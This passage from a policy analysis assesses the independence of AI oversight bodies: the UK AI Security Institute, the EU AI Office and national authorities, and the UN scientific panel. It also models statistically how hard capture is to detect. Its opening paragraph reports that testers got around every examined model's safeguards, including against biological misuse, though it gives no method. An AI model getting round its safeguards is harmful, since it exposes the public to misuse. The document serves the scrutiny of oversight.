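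The institute has nevertheless kept publishing uncomfortable results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. It also reported progress. On one measure, defeating a newer model's safeguards against biological misuse took over seven hours, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. The report did not name the models. In July 2026, UK AISI published results on the hacking abilities of two named Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

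The OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit the British institute with finding vulnerabilities list none from the American centre. These credits suggest that the institute searches thoroughly and that developers take it seriously. They are weaker evidence than a report by the institute itself, because developers decide what their documents include and may leave out whatever embarrasses them most. The American centre may also have reported flaws privately.

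The institute's conduct is better than its legal position would suggest. No public case shows how it would behave if a minister asked it to hold back a result. Its work has also rarely caused the government difficulty so far, because a developer can repair a safeguard in response to a finding without necessarily delaying the release. A law giving the institute a right to publish would be easiest to pass now, before ministers have a reason to object.

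### The EU AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three bodies, but it is a unit of the Commission's technology department, DG CONNECT, which also promotes European technology. The legal duty to act independently applies to the national authorities, not to the office.

Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared three ways to organise AI oversight at EU level: inside the Commission, in an agency at arm's length, or divided between the two. They favoured dividing it, which they expected to balance the Commission's control against an agency's distance. A separate agency might be less independent than its supporters hope, though. Novelli and colleagues cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department that oversees their subject.

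The office has done little so far by which to judge its independence. Its requests for information have not yet led to any announced finding against a provider. The office got its full powers only a few months ago, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of findings as suspicious. If it still had no findings after two years, and outside researchers had meanwhile documented serious violations, that would be much stronger evidence that it is not independent.

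National authorities supervise most uses of AI, and they matter indirectly for frontier models. When one company builds a high-risk product on another company's general-purpose model, the national authority oversees the product and has to cooperate with the office in Brussels. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 had officially done so, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026). Ten more had draft laws or proposals, and eight had announced nothing, so those 18 states had no officially designated authority whose independence could be checked.

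A government can weaken a new body's independence before it opens, as happened in Poland. The digital ministry first proposed a new commission with its own bureau, 100 staff and about 448 million złoty (€105 million) over ten years, arguing that EU law required independence and that AI specialists were scarce. The finance ministry objected to the cost and suggested using an existing organisation instead. The February 2026 compromise kept the commission but cut its ten-year budget by 38%, to about 278 million złoty, and left the digital ministry to supply its staff.

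An earlier draft tried to compensate for this by giving the commission's chair sole control over hiring and managing those staff. Later in February, the government returned that control to the ministry's director general, who would only have to cooperate with the chair. The draft still guaranteed members and staff independence in their supervisory work, but employees whose careers depend on the ministry may hesitate to investigate a company the ministry wants to attract. As far as the published record shows, this loss of independence resulted from an ordinary argument about public spending, and no developer had to lobby for it. In the scoring table above, the loss would appear only in the question about staff and budget, which is a good reason to publish each answer along with the subtotal.

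### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations panel on AI assesses evidence but cannot test models or give orders to developers, so its independence depends mainly on who chooses its members, questions and wording. States have a part in all three choices. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist of 40 experts, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The panel can therefore exist without the approval of the country where most frontier developers are based, but it still depends on states as a group.

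Tucker and colleagues compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. It is unclear whether governments will edit the AI panel's work in a similar way, or whether the panel sets its own agenda. Its secretariat is part of a UN office for digital technologies that has its own policies to promote. The panel's first report presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point", so a reader can't tell where the experts disagreed or whether anything was cut because a government objected.

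Line-by-line approval makes it harder for governments to dismiss the text later, an advantage that Tucker and colleagues do not discuss, but it also makes the text more cautious. If the AI panel adopts the practice, it should publish the experts' draft beside the approved version so that anyone can see what governments changed.

Tucker and colleagues also recommend that countries pay into a common pool instead of earmarking money, that a standing committee handle conflicts of interest, and that the panel's science be clearly separated from its secretariat. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, which the panel could copy. One of the five researchers, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the group is unlikely to simply dislike the idea of having one.

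### When nothing happens

A body that never blocks a release may be captured, or it may have had nothing dangerous to block. A calculation with invented numbers shows how slowly an assessor can tell the difference. Suppose the assessor initially thinks a body is equally likely to be captured or independent. Suppose also that a captured body never blocks a release, while an independent one blocks every release that deserves it. The table gives the probability that a body is captured, given that it has approved every release it reviewed.

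| Releases reviewed, none blocked | If 5% deserve blocking | If 1% deserve blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58% | 52% |
| 32 | 84% | 58% |
| 100 | 99% | 73% |

Thirty-two reviews is about a year's work by the earlier estimate. If one release in a hundred deserves blocking, the assessor can learn almost nothing from a year without a refusal. The assessor also doesn't know which column applies.

A strict body may refuse few models because developers repair them before submitting them. In that case, the number of safeguards that developers changed after a test is a better measure than the number of releases the body stopped. Frequent refusals may come from honest judgement, fear of blame, or a wish to protect large companies against newcomers. An assessor can look for the last of these by checking whether the body refuses small developers' models for flaws that it tolerates in large developers'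 models.

Other signs can also have innocent explanations. A director may resign because of illness or a better job, and a testing body may keep quiet because its results are dangerous. Secrecy is the hardest of these to check from outside because the evidence that would justify it is also secret. A body could make this easier by publishing a short register twice a year that lists how many tests it finished, how many reports it withheld, and who decided to withhold each one and on what legal ground. None of this would help an attacker. A legislative committee with security clearance could then read a sample of the withheld reports and say publicly whether the stated grounds applied.
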